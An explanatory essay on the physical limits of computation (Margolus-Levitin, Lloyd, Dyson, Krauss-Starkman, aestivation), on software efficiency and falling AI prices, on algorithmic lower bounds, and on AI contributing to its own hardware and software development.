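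This maximum applies to a system that alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can change states only half as fast, so Margolus and Levitin write that an extra joule adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second. An older bound used the spread of the system's energy instead of the average, and *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) combined the two.

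E is the energy a computer holds while it works, and in principle none of it has to become heat. One joule allows 6 × 10³³ operations if held for a second and 2 × 10⁴¹ if held for a year. The bound therefore limits speed but not operations per joule of heat.

Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) quotes Levitin as saying that the bound holds for "any choice of hardware and software". If so, the bound is the same whether people or AI systems design the machine. Levitin expected processors to reach it in 75 to 80 years if the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called that estimate extremely optimistic and expected Moore's law to last no more than 20 years.

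The theorem limits how often a system can reach a distinguishable state, which is not quite the same as limiting how many operations it can do. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed quantum computations with any number of steps that pass through only about three fully distinguishable states. The machine's position in the program is spread out like a broad wave, and each step moves the wave only slightly. The whole program can then run in about the minimum time the theorem sets for flipping one bit.

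Jordan still thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, but deriving a limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum information density and a maximum signal speed. For example, atoms in a solid are about 0.3 nanometres apart, and light takes about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to cover that distance, so no operation that links two neighbouring atoms can be faster. It is also unknown whether Jordan's machines could work despite errors.

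### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that all of its mass is available as energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc² and enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more parts does not change the total number of operations per second, because each part then runs proportionally slower.

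A system's memory capacity depends on its entropy, since a system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits. Lloyd estimated the largest possible entropy by treating the contents of the litre as pure radiation. The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvins and could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

| One kilogram as | Memory (bits) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
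| Radiation in one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

Lloyd compares the litre of radiation to a thermonuclear explosion and thinks it unlikely that anyone could contain it, let alone control it. The machine must also get rid of the information in its errors by radiating it through its surface. The surface can carry away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which limits the machine to about one error in 10 billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly as much as the Sun, and use up energy equivalent to its own mass in less than a nanosecond.

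The black hole computes at the same speed because it has the same energy. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, add that it would have too little memory to store the information from its errors unless it made fewer than about one error per 10¹⁵ operations. Its answer would also be scrambled in the radiation it emits, and decoding that radiation could be an extremely hard computation.

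Ordinary matter is the most plausible case, because small quantum computers already store bits on single atoms. But reading 10²³ bits at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

Gravity sets a more general limit on memory. According to Jordan, a region can hold at most about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. A one-litre sphere could hold about 5 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but storing that much would turn it into a black hole with the mass of seven Earths.

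Errors also limit the energy efficiency of these extreme machines. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that an operation with a small probability ε of going wrong creates about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy. At one error in 10 billion operations, this is 3 × 10⁻⁹ bits per operation. A computer that erased these bits at room temperature at the Landauer limit could perform about 10²⁹ operations per joule, far more than any computer that erases its data at every step. A better design can lower the error rate, but at any fixed error rate and temperature, even a reversible computer uses energy in proportion to the number of operations, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of them.

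### Endless thought on finite energy

A computer with finite energy could run forever only if the energy per operation kept falling. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to achieve this in *Time without end* (1979), a paper on whether life could survive indefinitely in an expanding, cooling universe.

Dyson assumed that thought depends on the structure of a brain or computer, not its material, and that a copy built to work at a lower temperature would have the same thoughts more slowly. The number of thoughts per second is then proportional to the temperature T. Each thought creates a fixed amount of entropy, so the energy it uses is also proportional to T, and the power is proportional to T². Halving the temperature halves the speed but cuts the power to a quarter, so each joule supports twice as many thoughts.

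The difficulty is getting rid of heat. As the temperature T falls, the power that a given amount of matter can radiate falls as T³, faster than the power the thinker uses, so below a certain temperature the thinker would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the thinker is active for only a fraction g of the time but radiates heat all the time.

In Dyson's example, both T and g fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking then falls as g × T, or t^(−3/4), so the total amount of thought grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Power falls as g × T², or t^(−9/8), which is fast enough to keep the total energy finite. By the time the universe was 100 million times its present age, a society would have used 90% of all the energy it would ever need, and the other 10% would last forever. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity would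 need as much energy in total as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

*The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls this combination of infinite thought and finite energy "Dyson's condition". Meeting this condition is not enough to guarantee endless new thoughts, because a finite number of atoms can store only a finite number of digital bits. Dyson therefore suggested analogue memory. For example, the angle between two stars could record a number with more and more digits as the universe expands, although its capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time. *Scientific Eschatology* points out that such a memory requires a universe in which entropy has no upper limit.

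### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Two decades later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed density of energy in empty space, usually called dark energy. In such a universe, a horizon surrounds every observer, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The horizon also gives off radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins.

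Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this radiation defeats Dyson's plan. A thinker cannot become colder than the radiation without spending energy on refrigeration. Once it reaches that temperature, the energy per thought stops falling, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

They also argued that the total is finite in any universe that expands forever. Matter thins out too quickly for a civilisation to collect infinite energy. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually break. A finite memory has to erase old information to make room for new. A reversible computer could avoid erasing, but with a finite number of states it would eventually repeat its computations.

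These objections are less firmly established than the one about temperature, because they depend on what kinds of machine are possible. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that the plan fails if the acceleration continues, but replied that its central idea still holds if analogue computers replace digital ones.

In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated the total for an accelerating universe. They imagined machines that travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and send it back. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for this, and the expansion of space removes seven eighths of the energy on the way back. The remaining 1/64, with a correction for the matter in today's universe, comes to about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing by kT ln 2 at the horizon's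 temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

That figure assumes that every bit uses energy, so strictly it limits the number of erasures. Reversible steps could allow more operations, but errors and finite memory would still require some erasure.

Krauss and Starkman conclude from this total that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show the calculation, but 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take 599 years, so they seem to have started from a single bit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second. If each operation processes one bit and the rate doubles every 18 months, computers would reach the limit in about 450 years. This limit is on the growth of total computing and would apply even if efficiency stopped improving.

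### Does it pay to wait?

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilisation might do better to save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested this as a reason why we see no aliens. They call the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvins. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the temperature of the horizon's radiation, and each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now.

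Their more realistic cases give much smaller gains. Waste heat warms the computer, so it has to work slowly to stay cold. Close to 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to leave. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvins more realistic, which would allow about 300 million times as many erasures per unit of energy as 3 kelvins. Using up the energy at that temperature would take more than 10⁴⁴ years, and matter may not last that long. To finish within 10³³ years, in case protons decay, the civilisation would have to work at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvins, which would reduce the gain to about 400,000 times.

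Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that the entropy of an erased bit must go into the background radiation, whose temperature would then determine the energy needed to erase the bit. Bennett and colleagues reply that the entropy can go into anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy.

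Erasing data uses up negentropy, the difference between the most entropy a system could have and the entropy it has now. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data, whatever the temperature of the sky. A blank memory is the simplest source, because swapping a random bit for a blank one clears the random bit without releasing heat. A hot and a cold object can also supply negentropy, because an engine running between them can power the erasure and put the entropy into the cold one.

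Today's universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and unburned fuel. A civilisation could use this negentropy now and lose nothing later, provided it kept the entropy inside matter it controlled. Waiting pays only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to one temperature. The background radiation is then the only place left to put entropy. For an object with heat capacity C at temperature T_R, and a background at T, the number of bits it can erase is

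N = C/(k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

With an object at 300 kelvins and the background at 3, the bracketed term is 94. Waiting until the background cools to 0.03 kelvins raises it to 9,990, about a hundred times as much. Using the object immediately and then continuously as the background cools adds almost nothing to the initial 94.

Bennett and colleagues therefore remove the reason to wait today, but under their formula waiting still helps at the end, when nothing else is out of equilibrium. This final gain may not be real, because both sides assume the background can absorb unlimited heat. Bennett and colleagues warn that the finite number of photons within reach could invalidate both arguments.

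The dispute also shows that the maximum number of erasures per joule depends on temperature. The Landauer limit allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature and about 4 × 10⁵² at the temperature of the horizon. The maximum per bit of negentropy is one erasure at any temperature.

### What kinds of unlimited growth remain

Of the three meanings of "without limit", infinite growth by a finite date is the least plausible. A computer with finite energy and density, and signals no faster than light, can do only a finite number of operations before any given date. Its efficiency could become infinite only if it produced no heat, and reversible machines approach zero heat only as their speed falls towards zero.

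Whether efficiency per operation can grow without limit depends on cosmology. A reversible machine can keep gaining efficiency at the same total speed only by adding mass. If the cosmological constant is real, the matter within reach is finite, so efficiency must eventually stop growing, and so must the total number of operations.

Any ceiling could be too distant to matter in practice. By Lloyd's calculation, a kilogram of ordinary matter would do 10⁴⁰ operations per second on single bits, while NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

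Recent observations have made the cosmological constant less certain. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of exploding stars adds to the evidence that dark energy changes over time. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also do not quite fit the standard theory. However, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that data from another large survey showed the signal only when combined with other data, and that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

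If dark energy faded away and the universe kept expanding, the minimum temperature and the figure of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would no longer apply. Dyson's plan would then face only the objections about energy collection, alarm clocks and memory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. Dyson concluded that thought would be finite in that case, because no thinker could speed up enough to fit an infinite number of thoughts into the time left. *The Beginning and the End* describes a rival proposal, the omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe would provide unlimited memory, energy and computing steps. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the limits would be much tighter if dark energy instead grew stronger.

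All these results also assume that physicists already know the relevant laws. Krauss and Starkman mention that strong gravity might let a civilisation avoid these limits by creating new universes and sending information into them, but they regard this as far more speculative than the rest of their argument.

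## How much useful work one operation can do

Physics limits how little energy an operation can use, but the number of operations a task takes depends on the program. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes 500 billion comparisons. A better method takes 19 million, so each comparison does 26,000 times as much useful work on the same chip.

### How software saves operations

The faster sorting method is a better algorithm, a different procedure that gives the same answer. AI developers can also get more from each operation in other ways.

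Caching means storing results instead of computing them again. Language models write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. A model that recomputed everything for each new token would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens to write 1,000. If it keeps its intermediate results, it processes each token once. Providers also reuse stored results when a customer sends the same text again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of such tokens at about a tenth of the usual one.

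A model's architecture is the arrangement of the calculations inside it. The biggest change came in 2017 and 2018, when Transformers replaced LSTMs. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can process all of a text's tokens in parallel and connect any two of them directly. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks but run only a few for each token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs), estimates that this reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of two to three.

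A model learns more from each training step if the text is more informative. In distillation, a large model generates training material for a small one, which can then do some of the same work with far fewer operations per token. Training the large model and generating the material also take operations. If distillation takes 10²⁴ operations and saves 10¹¹ per token, it takes 10¹³ tokens to recover the operations used.

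Some software improvements use the chip better without reducing the arithmetic. FlashAttention, for example, moves less data to and from memory, and according to the essay it made some training runs three times as fast. Such improvements let a chip perform more operations per second, but they don't increase the useful work each operation does. The chip's capacity limits these gains, so a program that uses 40% of it can become at most 2.5 times as fast this way.

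### Why the result has to stay fixed

Keeping the result the same throughout a comparison is simple for sorting, but not for language models, because their answers vary in quality. Researchers therefore measure how much computation a model needs to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks.

A benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability. A program that stored the answers would get every question right with almost no arithmetic, but it couldn't answer any others. The same thing happens to a lesser degree when benchmark questions end up in training data.

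A measure of efficiency depends on how much better one model is than another, and two scales of capability can differ on that even when they rank the models almost identically. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale, using ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of the ten, and six of those behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if questions had leaked. Dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but in one version of the analysis it cut the estimated annual fall in AI prices from 59% to 32%.

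### How fast training efficiency improves

The essay compares two estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

Both may overstate how quickly people invent better methods. Suppose Transformers were 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A company that adopted Transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its models would seem to have improved its software tenfold by 2025. The gain would be real for that company, but it would come from one old invention. Software efficiency therefore depends on the size of the training run and has no single value.

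Amodei's figure would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. The essay attributes part of that figure to double counting. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, better programming may bring it back to 60%. Counting this recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain, while also counting all the new chips as extra computing, counts the same improvement twice.

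The essay's own estimate is much lower. It puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The estimate also leaves out better data and the methods that let models handle long texts, which the writer considers important but does not quantify. The writer acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

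Nanochat is a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the total was measured, and other splits would fit it equally well.

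| Estimate | What it counts | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computation to reach a given level, including gains from larger scale | 2.8-fold |
| Amodei | Efficiency improvements of all kinds | about 4-fold |
| The essay | Learning algorithms since 2018 | about 1.3-fold |
| Nanochat and GPT-2 | Everything except cheaper hardware | about 1.9-fold |

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the last row misses any method that helps only large models.

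### The falling price of a benchmark score

Companies rarely publish how many operations their models use per answer, so researchers mostly use prices to study the efficiency of models in use.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same 13-fold rate for the period since 2023.

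Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach it for 0.04 cents, 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average rate, because the price of a performance level falls fastest when the level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

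The price decline would slow in this way if each level of performance had a minimum cost and the price were approaching it. But Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall may be lost profit, because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price available for those tokens, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI study reported falls of between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level, but it used the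 price per token and so missed the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning before they answer.

### Why other price measures fall more slowly

Zhu's index shows a much smaller fall. It uses 21,024 posted prices for AI models to estimate how price depends on capability each month. At constant capability, prices fell by 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies usually do, gives a fall of only 7% a year. The two figures differ because sellers price new models close to the weaker ones they replace. From January to July 2026, prices at constant capability did not fall.

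A hypothetical example shows how such measures can differ. In the first year, a company sells model A for $1 a question. In the second year, A still costs $1, a better model B costs $2, and a small model C matches A's score for 10 cents. The price of A has not changed, but the price of achieving A's score has fallen tenfold, and the price of the best available answer has doubled.

| Study | What stays fixed | Change in price a year |
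|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark score, reached in the cheapest way | 13-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score, among models offering the best value | 5 to 10-fold fall |
| Zhu | General capability, across all models on sale | 1.7-fold fall per token |
| Zhu | The model itself | 1.07-fold fall per token |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Nothing: the best model at each date | 3 to 18-fold rise |

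The last row reflects the growing amount of computation that the best models use. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much computation, so buyers who want the best score pay ten times more.

Choosing the cheapest model doesn't fully explain the gap between Zhu's result and the 13-fold fall. When Zhu followed only the lowest price above a fixed level of capability, that price fell by 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level, or about twofold at most. The rest of the gap could come from models that need fewer tokens per answer, or from Roodman and Bye including newly reached performance levels, whose prices fall fastest.

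The trend in cost per completed task would settle part of this question, but the evidence on it is weak. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported that this cost had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that result in November. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in July and August 2026, so the calculation had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. In the revised paper, two calculations show the cost per task rising and one shows it falling, but all three are consistent with no change. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure either.

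Finished work also takes more than a good benchmark score. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly.

The average price customers pay can also fall because they switch to cheaper models, which needn't involve any gain in efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that US businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Some of that fall came from switching, since the share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% over the last part of that period.

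### How much of the fall comes from software

To separate software from other causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Because anyone can download and run these models, competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The difference between the price fall for all models and the fall for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much profit margins shrank. Dividing the fall for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices gives the contribution of software.

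| Benchmark | Total fall a year | Margins | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The factors in each row multiply to the total. By this estimate, software made inference (running a trained model) about three times as efficient each year. The hardware factor assumes that prices fell by 30% a year. Rahman's study, the source cited for this figure, instead found a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a slightly smaller change. Using that finding would raise the software factor to about 3.5.

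The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, not just those offering the best value, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware prices. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for speed or for abilities GPQA doesn't measure. In support, they also cite the 3.1-fold gain from better models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported, but that was a rise in accuracy over two years, not a saving at a fixed score.

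The essay accepts the threefold figure and attributes it mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, small models trained on their output reach scores that once required a bigger model. If that is right, gains in inference efficiency would slow once the largest models stopped improving.

Losses, like profits, can distort prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr noted that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may be due to this subsidy. None of the price studies measures operations directly.

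### The least work a task can take

A fixed task needs some minimum number of operations, however good the software becomes. A program that finds the largest of n numbers has to look at all of them, since any number it skipped might be the largest. It also needs at least n − 1 comparisons, because it must rule out all but one number and each comparison rules out only the smaller of two.

Sorting has a higher minimum. A list of n different items can be in n! possible orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a program that sorts by comparing pairs of items has to determine which one it was given. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

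| Items | Comparing every pair | Merge sort, at most | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 8,530 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 18.95 million | 18.49 million |

Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, sorts small groups and then combines them. For a million items, no future method that sorts by comparing items can reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

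The limit holds only for methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two of them. It still has to read all n marks, so it takes at least n steps.

For many tasks, the known minimum number of operations is far below what the best programs use. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 2 billion operations. The matrices contain 2 million numbers, and one operation can use two of them, so any method needs at least a million operations. Better algorithms could therefore reduce the count by at most a factor of 2,000. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that some of this reduction is possible by multiplying two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, a method that also works on blocks of a larger matrix.

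The gap is wider still for language tasks. If each operation produces one character, writing a 3,000-character page takes at least 3,000 operations. A program that uses 10¹³ operations to translate the page could become about three billion times more efficient before it reached that limit. The true minimum for a good translation is almost certainly much higher, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

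### Spanning trees

In late November 2026, the minimum spanning tree problem became another task for which the minimum number of operations is nearly known. For example, an engineer has a list of possible cable links between towns, each with a cost, and wants the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. The simplest good method sorts the links from cheapest to most expensive and accepts each one in turn, unless it joins two towns that are already connected. For a million links, the sorting takes about 19 million comparisons.

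Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, recounts why any method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network needs at least m/2 comparisons when the network has m links and every link is part of some loop. If a program never compares one of the links with another, that link could be the cheapest or the most expensive without changing the result of any comparison. It belongs in the answer in the first case but not in the second, so the program would sometimes be wrong. Every link must therefore be compared at least once, and since each comparison covers only two links, this takes at least m/2 comparisons.

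Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that a method using random choices can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to m on average. Nobody knew whether a method without random choices could always do so until 23 November 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying them. Because the number of steps grows no faster than m, later methods can improve on theirs only by a constant factor.

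That constant can still be large. The first explicit guarantee, by Eriksson, was 944 comparisons per link, which is fewer than sorting the links would take only if the network has more than about 10²⁸⁴ of them. Bosagh Zadeh then lowered the guarantee to 5.824 per link and proved that some networks require more than 1.641, so the guarantee can improve by at most another factor of 3.55. For a million links, the new guarantee is about a third as many comparisons as sorting. These figures count only comparisons, not the program's other work.

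Proving that a task needs more than one comparison per link took a new argument. Counting the possible answers, as for sorting, can't show this, because m links have only 2ᵐ subsets. Bosagh Zadeh illustrates the solution with six towns and all 15 possible links between them:

1. Divide the towns into two groups of three, which can be done in ten ways. Make the three links inside one group the cheapest, the three inside the other group the next cheapest, and the nine links between the groups the most expensive.
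2. The cheapest network leaves out the most expensive link in each group and includes the cheapest link between the groups. Finding these takes at least 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 comparisons whose outcomes are not known in advance, so the program must allow for at least 2¹² sequences of outcomes.
3. The answer reveals which division was used, so no sequence can serve two divisions. The program needs at least 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 sequences. Fifteen comparisons allow only 32,768, so some costs require at least 16.

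Counting answers alone would give a minimum of 11. The proof for larger networks repeats the division at 40 levels.

Algorithms for related problems are also improving. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) gives a method for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network, and the number of steps it takes is nearly proportional to the network's size. OpenAI's models helped with some of the paper's proofs.

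### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some yes-or-no questions about whole numbers have no fastest program. For any speed-up one can specify, such as from 2ᵗ steps to t, there is a question for which every correct program can be replaced by another correct program that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

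Blum constructed such questions by making the right answer depend on a numbered list of all possible programs. For each input in turn, the rule finds the first program still on the list that would answer within a set time limit, makes the correct answer the opposite of that program's, and strikes the program off. Working out the correct answer therefore means simulating the programs on the list. Programs further down have shorter time limits, so the early ones take longest to simulate. Each program is struck off at most once, so a programmer who knew if and when each of the first 100 was struck off could store that information and simulate only the later ones. Storing the same information for the first 1,000 would save even more time.

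This theorem does not imply unlimited gains in software efficiency, because the gains are guaranteed only for "all but finitely many inputs". In an invented series of programs, for example, program k takes 2ᵏ steps to read its stored information and, for an input number n, n/2ᵏ steps to do the rest.

| Program | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps when n is 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 31,282 | 2,001 | 32,799 | 1,048,577 |

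Each program beats the one before it once n is large enough, so no program is best for every n. But for n = 1,000,000, program 10 is best, and later programs do worse. In Blum's problems too, a program may gain its advantage only on inputs larger than any computer could hold. Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn each program for such a problem into a much faster one, so finding the next program may be impossible in practice.

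These problems are artificial, and nobody has found an everyday task that behaves this way. For tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, a 1973 result by Leonid Levin rules out endless speed-ups beyond a constant factor. Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. Apart from checking time, it is slower than the fastest program for the task by only a constant factor. That factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the fastest program's length, so the method is useless in practice.

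### A finite list of programs

A simpler argument shows that every task a given machine can do has a minimum number of operations. A computer with S bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so it can start with at most 2ˢ combinations of program and stored data. Each combination that completes the task takes a definite number of operations, and since there are finitely many combinations, one of those numbers must be the smallest.

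This proves that software efficiency has a limit for a fixed task on fixed hardware, but it does not show what the limit is. One gigabyte of memory can hold about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion combinations of bits, so nobody could test them all. A programmer who finds a faster program learns that the previous one was not the best, but not how close the new one is to the limit.

More memory can raise the ceiling, because a program can look up answers instead of calculating them. A table of all products of two 4-bit numbers has 256 entries and replaces multiplication with a single lookup. The same table for 64-bit numbers would need 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries, far beyond any memory people could build. Even unlimited memory would not remove the ceiling, because the program would still have to read the question and write out the answer.

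The same programs are possible whether humans or AI systems write them, so the best possible program is the same for both. How close anyone gets to it, and how soon, may depend a great deal on who is searching.

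## When AI improves its own hardware and software

The best possible program for a task is the same whoever writes it, but AI could change how quickly anyone finds it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design an even better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term recursive self-improvement for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including one that soon stalls.

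### Three loops and their delays

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better programs and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. The first two can raise efficiency, while the third raises the total amount of computing.

The loops run at different speeds. Engineers can test and install a faster version of an existing program within days, but a new AI model takes weeks or months to train. A new chip usually takes more than a year to design and then months to manufacture. A factory takes several years to build, and IBM expects its nanostack transistor to reach production in five years at the earliest.

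Ord calls the time it takes to go around a loop once its generation time. A short generation time can matter more than a large improvement per cycle. Software that became 10% more efficient every two weeks would improve about 12-fold in a year, while chips that became three times as efficient every two years would improve only 1.7-fold.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add a financial feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They consider it obvious that this already happens within individual AI companies.

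### What AI does in research and chip design

AI already does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human code review has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the others. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done.

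AI has also taken on work beyond coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports Anthropic's finding that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also reports that the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on AI coding to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show how much researchers use AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

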